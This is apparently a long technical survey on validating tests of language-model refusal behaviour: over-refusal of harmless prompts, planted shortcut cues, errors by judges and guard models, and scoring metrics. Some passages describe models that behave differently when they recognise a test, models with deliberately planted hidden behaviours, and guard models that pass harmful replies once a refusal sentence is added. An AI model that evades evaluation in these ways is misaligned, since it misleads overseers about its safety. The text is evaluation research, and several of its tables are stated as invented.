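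A program scored all these replies by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". It would count a refusal worded differently as an answer, as the paper acknowledges. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the 95-point difference on maths problems, but they could explain much of the 7-point rise in harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench.

### The same requests with different refusals

Changing only the refusal texts in the training data helped Kim and Kim's other three models as well as Llama. None of the four had earlier refusal training that could have confused the results. The table compares replies that give a stock refusal sentence and then a reason with replies that give only a reason naming the particular act. The AdvBench column gives the range across all the versions they trained.

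| Model | AdvBench requests answered, all versions | Safe XSTest prompts answered, refusal sentence and reason | Safe XSTest prompts answered, specific reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2–4% | 39% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 1–6% | 49% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–2% | 44% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1–3% | 37% | 72% |

Versions that differed by 28 to 41 points on XSTest scored almost the same on AdvBench, so a developer who relied on AdvBench could easily have chosen one that refused most harmless lookalikes. The versions with specific reasons did slightly worse on MaliciousInstruct, a second set of harmful requests, where compliance rose from 2% to 5% for Llama and from 0% to 8% for Mistral.

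Several follow-up experiments narrowed down the cause. Shortening the reasons to one sentence, about the length of a bare refusal, kept most of the benefit, so length was not the cause. Starting every reason with "Thank you for asking!" reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 71% to 44%, almost as low as with a refusal sentence. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening causes false refusals even when it contains no refusal, perhaps because the model learns to produce it whenever a prompt resembles the harmful training requests.

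Kim and Kim also planted a cue directly. They trained five models on the same 256 harmful requests. For each model, they chose a different word and added a refusal sentence only to replies where the request contained that word, which was about 51 requests. They tested the models on harmless prompts, 50 for each word. The middle column averages the four models whose refusal sentence went with a different word.

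| Word in the harmless prompt | Answered, no refusal sentences in training | Answered, sentence tied to another word | Answered, sentence tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

The comparison between the last two columns is the fairest, because all five models had seen about the same number of refusal sentences. Tying the sentence to a word reduced answers to prompts with that word by 11 points on average. For "money", comparing the first column with the last would overstate the effect, because compliance fell by 24 points but 18 of those were unrelated to which word the sentence was tied to.

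Each single-model figure is based on 50 prompts, so the 6-point effect for "money" comes from only three of them. The overall pattern is more convincing because, for every word, the model trained to link that word with refusal answered the fewest prompts. If the five labels were shuffled at random, this would happen only once in 120 times. The planted shortcut was fairly weak, since every training reply declined the request and the word predicted only how the reply began. A test that can detect an effect of this size would be very useful.

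### Planting shortcuts of different strengths

Developers also need to know how strong a shortcut must be before a test detects it. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) shows how to control a shortcut's strength in a simpler task, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In a chosen share of the training examples, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. He then tested the models on sentences without this cue.

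Trained without the planted cue, Llama 3.2 1B was right on 93.2% of these clean sentences. With the cue in 99% of training examples, it was right on 49.0%, no better than guessing. Gemma 3 1B fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. With the cue in only 90% of examples, Llama already did 14.4 points worse on clean sentences than on sentences with the cue.

The share of examples with the cue only partly measures strength. Those runs used 2,000 training examples, so at 99% only 20 lacked the cue. In later runs with 10,000 examples, 100 lacked it, and Llama's accuracy on clean sentences was 69.6%. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed, at 61.2%. Developers should report the number of counterexamples in the training data as well as the percentage of examples with the cue.

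Singh's second cue was a label, "Speaker 1:" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. A probe could read the label almost perfectly from the models' activations, yet Gemma still classified 84.2% of clean sentences correctly when 99% of its training examples had the label. A test that flagged a model whenever a probe could detect the cue would have greatly overstated the problem.

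Singh proposes a different internal measure, the cosine similarity between the probe directions for sentiment and for the cue. It was much higher for capitals than for speaker labels, as he had hoped. But in the larger runs it was only 0.007 for Llama with speaker labels, although that model did 14 points worse without the labels, so the measure missed a real shortcut. His results also need replication, because he reports that a training penalty based on the measure improved accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four of the capitals and word-overlap experiments, which would be a surprising coincidence.

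A planted cue is useful only if the model learns it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) checked this for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They added training examples containing special tokens that determined the label, enlarging each data set by 20%, then trained one classifier on the enlarged set and another on the original. They tested both on examples whose labels depended only on the tokens. The classifiers trained with the planted cue got at least 99.7% right, and the others got 50%. In one version, the label depended on which of two tokens came first, which a word-count baseline cannot detect.

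### Refusal at successive points in training

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, offer another way to check a test. Nobody has planted a cue in them, but they come from the same training run and can behave very differently. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a Mistral 7B model as it trained on a constantly updated collection of jailbreak attacks. They tested it with one fixed set of attacks throughout and, at three checkpoints, with attacks made for that checkpoint. Three people also rated the model's replies to 60 harmless prompts without knowing which checkpoint had produced them.

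| Training step | Fixed attacks that succeeded | New attacks that succeeded | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Harmless prompts with a clearly helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25% |

Anyone choosing the checkpoint with the lowest attack success would have picked step 50 or 100, when the model refused every safe XSTest prompt. By step 500, it was more vulnerable to attack but also more selective. We can roughly measure selectivity by subtracting the share of safe prompts the model refused from the share of fixed attacks it resisted. This difference rose from 0 percentage points at step 50 to 30 at step 250 and 52 at step 500. With the new attacks, it was 0, −8 and 16 at the same steps. The measure is only a guide because the harmful and harmless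 prompts were not matched pairs.

A low false-refusal rate can also be misleading. When Lan and colleagues removed a small set of refusal-related directions from the step-50 model's activations, its refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts fell from 100% to zero, but every reply to the 60 harmless prompts was empty or nonsensical.

This study trained one model with one random seed, so other models may follow a different course. Lu and colleagues also saw false refusals appear early in safety fine-tuning, when the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10%. Developers who save checkpoints can run the harmful and harmless tests on each one with little extra work to see whether false refusals are still falling when training stops.

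### A validation recipe

A developer can combine these methods to validate a whole set of tests. The first step is to choose a bland cue that the starting model ignores, such as the closing sentence "I need this by Friday." One copy of the model trains on data in which 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones end with that sentence. A second copy trains on the same requests and replies, but with the sentence in 50% of each group. If there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, both copies see the sentence equally often, and only its link with refusal differs:

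planted strength = P(cue | harmful) − P(cue | harmless)

The difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the first copy and 0 for the second. Changing the percentages makes the shortcut weaker or stronger. The developer should repeat the process with several random seeds, because any two training runs differ somewhat by chance. The developer should also repeat it with other kinds of cue, such as an alarming word or a grammatical form.

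A third copy can be trained on the same requests and replies, with the replies shuffled among the requests. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) used such a copy in an experiment on rejecting claims that lack evidence. The properly trained model wrongly rejected 1.1% of well-founded claims, while the shuffled copy rejected 91.1%. A shuffled copy of a refusal model would probably also refuse indiscriminately, so running a test on it can show whether the test can distinguish blanket caution from reliance on a cue.

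Next, the developer checks that the planted copy really learned the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this for image classifiers with a score that is easy to adapt to refusals:

reliance = P(model refuses x with the cue added | model answers x without it)

They counted a model as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue. Refusal models with weaker shortcuts will often fall in between, and developers can keep them to see how sensitive the tests are. The requests in this check must differ from those in the tests, or the tests will seem to work only because they repeat the check.

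Attempts to plant a behaviour in a model often fail. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released a collection of models with planted behaviours for research of this kind. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them, and only 7 passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an unaltered model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 points. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend also measuring the behaviour without its trigger, in case it has become unconditional, and checking that the model has kept its general abilities.

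The people who run the tests should not know which copy is which or what the cue is, because a test that works only for someone who already knows what to look for is of little use on a new model. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge image classifiers using three kinds of explanation. None helped people who had not been told about possible cues. Among people who had been told, only one kind helped, and only when the cue was easy to see. Some explanation methods also pointed to a cue in models that did not use it.

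Finally, the developer unblinds the results and compares the tests. The figures here are invented.

| Test | Flagged, planted word (of 10) | Flagged, planted closing sentence (of 10) | Flagged, balanced (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on a harmful list | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contrast set with alarming words | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Paraphrased harmful requests | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Encoded harmful requests | 6 | 5 | 11 |

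The paraphrase test is worth keeping for both cues. The contrast set is excellent at detecting reliance on alarming words but detects almost no reliance on the closing sentence, which its prompts don't contain. The encoding test flags about half of the models regardless of what they learned, perhaps because many of them cannot read the encoding, so it needs a comprehension check before it can be used to detect shortcuts. The refusal rate detects neither cue.

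### Planted shortcuts may be unusually easy to find

Detection rates depend on how the developer planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools and asked it to identify the hidden behaviour in each of 56 models. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with only a chat interface and 58.0% with the best tool. With that same tool, its success rate was 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples. Another tool, meant to make the models more honest, reduced success to 22.3%.

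Differences in how strongly the models showed their behaviour could have caused some of this variation. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared models that showed their behaviour about equally strongly and still found large differences in how well tools that read activations could identify it. The behaviour was often harder to identify when the researchers had included it in the data for normal preference training instead of adding it in a separate stage afterwards.

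Such separate, narrow training can leave obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found them in 33 models, even in activations on unrelated text, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data indiscriminately, and prefer to average the altered model's weights with those of the original:

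W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_altered

Here q runs from 0, which restores the original model, to 1, which keeps the full alteration. Intermediate values could also produce a series of refusal models that rely more and more on a shortcut, although developers would have to measure how much each model relies on it.

The recipe above avoids some of these problems by planting the cue in the refusal data, so the altered copy goes through the same training as the real model. But a natural shortcut may involve several weak cues, none as consistent as a sentence that a developer inserted, so a test that finds 80% of planted shortcuts will probably find fewer of the natural ones.

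## Can the scoring of replies mislead?

Every test described so far needs a label for each of the model's replies, and wrong labels can suggest a shortcut that isn't there or hide a real one. For example, a labelling program may label a hesitant reply as a refusal, so a model that adds a warning before it answers questions about scams will seem to refuse them.

### Four ways to label a reply

The simplest way to score replies is with a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot". Testers can also use a classifier, which is a model trained on replies that people have labelled. Other options are to have a general language model judge the replies using written instructions, or to have people read them. The table shows how these methods can go wrong on harmless requests.

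| Reply | What it amounts to | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't give cooking advice, but most people boil an egg for seven minutes." | An answer | Any automatic method may label it a refusal |
| "Questions about scam texts are best left to your bank." | A refusal | Phrase matching finds no refusal |
| "I'm sorry, but I cannot come to your party", in a letter the user asked for | An answer | Phrase matching finds a refusal |
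| "Of course! Here is your bread recipe:", with nothing after it | Neither | A judge may label it an answer |
| "B", when the user asked for a poem | Nonsense | A classifier may label it unsafe |

Phrase matching can work fairly well, though a trained classifier may do better. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people labelled replies to XSTest prompts. Where all three agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time and the WildGuard classifier 96.3%.

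Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 82% to 90% of 50 replies, and a panel of three automatic judges agreed with each annotator on 88% to 90%. An automatic method can therefore agree with a person about as often as another person would, but its errors may all go in one direction. The panel differed from the human majority on five replies, and it labelled all five as refusals when the majority did not. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of eight disagreements went the same way, in a sample chosen to include many difficult cases. Such errors make a model look both safer and more overcautious than it is.

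The size of the error can also differ between models. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, gave 26 models survey questions about social values and used a small language model to detect refusals. Three people read 500 of the replies it labelled as refusals and found a real answer in 136 (27.2%). Some models said they had no survey data and then gave an estimate. Others said they could not offer personal opinions, then gave the requested number as a hypothetical.

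Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often models refused sensitive questions than ordinary ones. Correcting the labels reduced this difference from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points on average, but from 20.5 to 1.9 points for one model, FANAR-1.9B. A tester who studied only FANAR and used the uncorrected labels would have mistaken its wordy style for a strong reaction to sensitive topics.

A judge also has to apply the developer's policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety departed from what they already treated as safe. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond normal variation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently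 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, which is a problem when scoring a model meant to refuse fraud. They do better with explicit harms such as violence.

### Guard models that mistake refusal wording for safety

Testers often use guard models to label replies, and these can have shortcuts of their own. Feng and colleagues audited WildGuard's training data and found no reply that was both a refusal and harmful. They also tested nine guards from six families by adding refusal sentences to harmful replies from two test sets, 282 from WildGuardTest and 394 from Aegis2 Test. A guard failed on a reply if it had correctly labelled the original harmful and at least one of three refusal sentences changed the label to "unharmful".

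The researchers then tried to remove the shortcut from seven of the guards without retraining them. They selected 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had changed a guard's label, along with ordinary examples that the guard should still handle as before. They used an optimisation procedure on these examples to find the attention heads and neurons that contributed most to the shortcut, then switched them off permanently. The table gives failure rates before and after this correction.

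| Guard | Sentence at start, WildGuardTest: before | After | Sentence at end, Aegis2 Test: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 2.9% | 59.4% | 5.8% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 11.7% | 23.7% | 14.2% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 8.5% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 18.1% | 0.4% | 39.1% | 3.6% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 6.4% | 0.4% | 23.9% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 8.9% | 0.4% | 12.7% | 1.5% |
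| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

The average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44% for sentences at the start of WildGuardTest replies. The correction used only examples with the sentence at the start, but it also worked when the sentence was at the end. The correction and these tests used the same three sentences, so the results do not show whether the correction works with other wordings.

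Some of the improvement also seems to come from labelling more replies harmful in general. LlamaGuard-3-1B's recall on unaltered WildGuardTest replies rose from 64% to 77%, but its F1 score fell slightly, so its precision must have dropped from about 70% to 56%.

The two remaining guards were trained on Aegis2, which has more varied safe replies, including some that explain a danger or suggest an alternative. Refusal sentences made these guards fail on about 5% of harmful replies, and unrelated control sentences made them fail on 4% to 5%. This fits the idea that the training data caused the shortcut, though the guards also differ in other ways.

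The shortcut affects refusal labels as well as harm labels. Adding a refusal sentence to the start of a harmful reply could change WildGuard's label from "compliance" to "refusal" for 51.5% of the WildGuardTest replies. WildGuard agreed with people on 96.3% of XSTest replies, so it works well on ordinary replies, but it is a poor choice for scoring a model that often says it cannot help and then helps.

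### Nonsense that counts as harm

Fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to write normal replies, and judges may mistake the damage for a change in safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless data sets: general instructions, school maths, science problems with reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and true-or-false reading questions. After each of five passes through the data, they sent the models 1,840 harmful prompts and used LlamaGuard-3-8B to judge the replies. The table gives results for the Qwen models that did best on each task with a checkable answer.

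| Training data | Qwen-3-4B, replies judged unsafe | Qwen-3-8B, replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School maths | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| True or false | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Both models scored as much more dangerous after multiple-choice training, partly because LlamaGuard labelled many single-letter replies unsafe. The models gave these replies because they had learned to answer everything as if it were a multiple-choice question, and a single letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime. A one-word reply can occasionally be harmful, for instance if it agrees with a prejudiced question, but this cannot explain why letters in reply to requests for instructions were labelled unsafe.

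Low scores can mislead in the same way. If a model answers "FALSE" to every request and the judge labels these answers safe, the model will appear to refuse harmful requests perfectly.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared LlamaGuard's harmfulness scores with a second judge's compliance scores for models trained on general instructions. These models rarely produced nonsense, and their compliance scores were usually higher than their harmfulness scores, so they often gave safe replies that were not refusals. For the smallest Llama model, harmfulness fell during training while compliance rose. The choice of judge would therefore have determined whether this model appeared to become safer or more willing to help with harmful requests.

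The results also depended on the choice of prompts. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but more on a set of prompts taken from BeaverTails.

### Good replies that neither refuse nor comply

Some developers no longer train models to choose between answering in full and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model learns three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. If a user asks how car thieves work, for example, the policy permits a broad overview of well-known methods but no practical guidance.

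During reinforcement learning, one score s measures how well a reply keeps to the safety policy and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h · s

A detailed reply that seriously breaks the policy has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. A refusal to write a fake bank message that offers to write a genuine fraud warning instead might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6.

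OpenAI compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. Human raters judged 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The raters used their own judgment of safety and didn't see OpenAI's policy, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's definition of safety or on an automatic judge.

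Labelling each reply "refuse" or "comply" is too crude for testing whether such a model learned a shortcut. A partial answer is often right for a harmful request, but it fails a harmless one if it leaves out something the user needed. Testers should therefore record separately whether a reply gives harmful help and how fully it meets the user's legitimate need. In the pair score, the reply to the harmful request passes if it is coherent and gives no harmful help, and the reply to the harmless request passes only if it properly answers the request.

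The second score can also reveal a shortcut that refusal counts miss. A model might answer every harmless question about scams but give vaguer answers when the question contains the word "scam". Comparing the helpfulness of its answers to the same question with and without that word would show this.

### The same request can get different replies

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next word. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 replies.

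Much of this variation was between refusals and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of prompts with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also increased the share of prompts whose labels differed between seeds, from 5.1% to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The judge caused some of the changes. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same reply all five times to 154 prompts, but the judge labelled those identical replies inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. When two judges labelled the same 35,005 replies, the overall refusal rate was 87.0% with one and 80.4% with the other.

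Random variation matters particularly when testers compare two versions of a request. Suppose a model refuses both the original and a paraphrase 80% of the time, so the wording makes no difference. If testers collect one reply to each, the model will refuse one version and answer the other in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Testers therefore need to know how often two replies to the original wording differ in this way. Only a higher rate of disagreement between the original and the paraphrase is evidence that the wording affects the model's decision.

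At temperature 0, one reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, the match rate was 90.3% for one reply and 94.8% for the majority of three. These rates are somewhat inflated because the five replies include the ones being checked. Testers should use the temperature users will get, even if a lower one gives more stable results.

### Models that recognise a test

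Accurate labels and repeated sampling cannot correct for a model that behaves differently because it detects a test. The labels would be correct for the test, but the model's behaviour there would be a poor guide to what users will see. Prompts from a well-known benchmark are a risk, since they may have been in the model's training data. A bare list of crimes with no system prompt or earlier conversation is also a risk, because it is unlike most real use.

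Testers can check whether the model recognizes a test by placing both requests in each matched pair in two settings, one typical of a benchmark and one that resembles ordinary use. If the model refuses harmful requests less often in the realistic setting but treats harmless ones the same in both, it may have recognized the test. The added text could also have distracted the model or supplied a new cue, so a third version should add the same amount of unrelated text but still look like a test. If the model writes out its reasoning, any mention of being tested is further evidence, though it may recognize a test without mentioning it.

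### A scoring protocol

The first step is to check that replies are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which shows how surprising a reply is to a separate language model. For a reply of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Nonsense tends to have high perplexity, but a fluent reply to the wrong question can have low perplexity, and scores for one-word replies are unreliable. Testers should therefore also read a sample of replies to check that they address the request. They should report incoherent replies separately instead of counting them as refusals or harmful answers. This check of the model's writing is separate from the comprehension check, which tests whether the model can read the request.

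Next, people label a sample of the coherent replies without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model wrote them. Harmful and harmless requests, plain and encoded text, and each refusal model need separate samples, because judges can become much less accurate when the kind of reply changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' performance fell close to chance on replies to adversarial attacks.

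Testers then collect several replies to each request and average the labels to estimate the probability of refusal. Five replies at temperature 1 are a reasonable start. Extra replies improve the estimate for each request, but they don't replace a wider variety of requests.

Finally, testers can correct the measured refusal rate for the judge's known errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method from medical statistics. Let θ be the true refusal rate and p the rate that the judge reports. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity q₀ is the share of other replies that it labels correctly. The reported rate combines correctly labelled refusals with other replies that the judge mistakes for refusals:

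p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 30% of a model's replies to harmless requests as refusals. Human labels show that the judge correctly identifies 95% of refusals (q₁ = 0.95) and 80% of answers (q₀ = 0.80). The corrected refusal rate is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 13%. If the judge labels 90% of replies to harmful requests as refusals, with the same error rates, the corrected rate is 93%. The correction widens the gap between the two rates from 60 to 80 percentage points, so the model tells harmful and harmless requests apart much better than the raw labels suggest.

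The next table shows why each condition needs its own human labels. The model gives more confused replies to encoded requests, and the judge often misclassifies these as refusals, which lowers its specificity to 0.65.

| Harmless requests | Judge's refusal rate | Specificity used | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 0.80 | 13% |
| Encoded, with error rates from plain text | 40% | 0.80 | 27% |
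| Encoded, with its own error rates | 40% | 0.65 | 8% |

Reusing the error rates from plain text makes encoding appear to double false refusals, when it actually reduced them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data. Two judges marked one model's answers to biology questions much more accurately than another's, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models showed, with high confidence, the wrong model as more accurate.

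How testers choose the sample matters as well. If they check only replies that the judge labelled as refusals, as in the study of survey questions, they learn how many of those labels are wrong but not how many refusals the judge missed. A random sample gives both error rates, though it may contain few refusals. Testers can instead sample from both groups of the judge's labels and use

θ = p · v + (1 − p) · w

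where v is the share of supposed refusals that people confirm and w is the share of supposed answers that people call refusals. In the plain-text example, v is about 42% and w about 1%, which again gives 13%. This version works only for the condition that supplied the sample.

The judge's error rates are estimated from human labels on a plain-text sample of 100 real refusals and 100 answers. Uncertainty in those rates alone gives a margin of about 9 percentage points around the 13%. Most of this comes from specificity, which is measured on the answers, so labelling another 100 answers would narrow the margin more than labelling another 100 refusals.

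Some judges are too inaccurate for their results to be corrected. If q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, the judge labels refusals and answers almost alike, and small errors in the human sample can greatly change the corrected result. A judge that reports no refusals is equally uninformative on its own, because it may have missed every one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes the same point about a judge that reported no failures in a customer-service system. In these cases, people have to label enough replies to estimate the rate directly.

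## How should the results be combined into a decision?

After running these tests and correcting the rates for judge error, a developer knows how often the model refuses each kind of harmful and harmless request. The six candidate rules would produce different patterns across these rates, and no single rate shows which rule the model learned.

### What each rule predicts

Suppose the harmful requests in the fine-tuning data are all commands about fraud and usually contain words like "scam". The table shows how a model following only one rule would respond to eight kinds of request. Suppose also that the model can read the encoded requests and that each kind of harmless request contains only the cue named in the table.

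| Request | Keyword rule | Topic rule | Phrasing rule | Blanket caution | Odd-format rule | Harm-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, as in training | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmful, held-out fraud typology without the usual words | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmful, reworded as a question without the usual words | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
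| Harmful, encoded | Unclear | Refuses | Unclear | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, with an alarming word | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless, about fraud | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless, phrased as a command | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless, encoded | Answers | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

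The unclear entries depend on whether the rule reacts to the encoded text itself or to the words that the model decodes from it.

Harm-tracking refusal, the topic rule and blanket caution all produce the same results on the four kinds of harmful request. Testing another harmful category, such as stalking, would identify the topic rule but not blanket caution. Each of the six rules produces a different pattern of refusals on the four kinds of harmless request. But a harm-tracking model and a model that answers everything would both answer all of these, so the developer also needs to test harmful requests, preferably reworded ones. Among these candidates, only a harm-tracking model would refuse the reworded harmful requests and answer all four kinds of harmless request.

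Real models probably mix several rules, so the results will be percentages rather than a clean pattern. If a model refuses 40% of harmless requests with an alarming word but only 5% of the other three kinds, its refusals probably depend partly on alarming words. The table covers only six rules, and a model may follow one that isn't listed. For instance, a model that refuses whatever sounds bad could refuse every kind of harmful request in the test, and the developer would need harmless requests with a hostile or secretive tone to detect that rule.

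### Averages and minimum requirements

The next table shows invented results for four models, along with invented minimums. Each result is the percentage of correct responses, meaning refusals of harmful requests and answers to contrast items.

| Test | Minimum | Model A | Model B | Model C | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful prompts refused | 90 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
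| Held-out typologies refused | 80 | 62 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Readable obfuscated inputs refused | 80 | 55 | 88 | 70 | 100 |
| Contrast items answered | 85 | 58 | 93 | 98 | 0 |
| Average | | 68 | 92 | 92 | 75 |

The model that refuses everything has a higher average than A because refusing raises the score on three of the four tests. B and C have the same average, but C answers 30% of harmful requests when someone rewords or encodes them. Only B meets the minimum requirements.

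Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the contrast items get half the total weight, the model that refuses everything scores 50 and A scores 65. But C still scores high even though it fails on obfuscated inputs.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on 1 December, a composite of five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score is a mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis points out that without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. How much including them lowers that model's score depends on the kind of mean. If refusals had two-thirds of the weight, it would score 67 with a weighted arithmetic mean and 0 with a weighted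 harmonic mean.

The index is meant to help users and decision-makers choose between models. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and it leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment. A single score is convenient for comparing models, but it can't show which rule a model learned.

Composite scores can also hide a change within one model. Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice and looked for changes in unrelated behaviour in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, but the share of good answers fell by about 18 percentage points on questions about whether the model would seek resources or influence it didn't need. Because a result chosen for its size is likely to be exaggerated, Kaplan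 then wrote new questions of this kind and found a fall of 12 points.

Minimum requirements also have drawbacks. If the minimum is 80%, a model that scores 79% fails and one that scores 81% passes, despite the small difference. Each extra test also gives a good model another chance to fail by bad luck. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of eight independent tests will pass all eight only 66% of the time. Bad luck on one test affects an average less, so developers can use minimums to decide which models are acceptable and an average to rank those that pass. Item response theory, which estimates a model's general level from many requests, can also help with ranking, but it still lets a strong result on one test compensate for a weak one on another.

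### Separation and readiness to refuse

Two models can refuse harmless requests at different rates because one is better at telling them from harmful ones or because it is simply less ready to refuse. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these explanations. It assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses if the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual definitions:

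d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.97) = 1.88. The separation, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

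For model A, H is 0.97. F is 0.42 because the model answered 58% of the contrast items. Its separation is z(0.97) − z(0.42) = 1.88 + 0.20 = 2.1.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 42% | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| B | 97% | 7% | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −2.8 |

The function z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so the last row uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, with an assumed 200 requests of each type.

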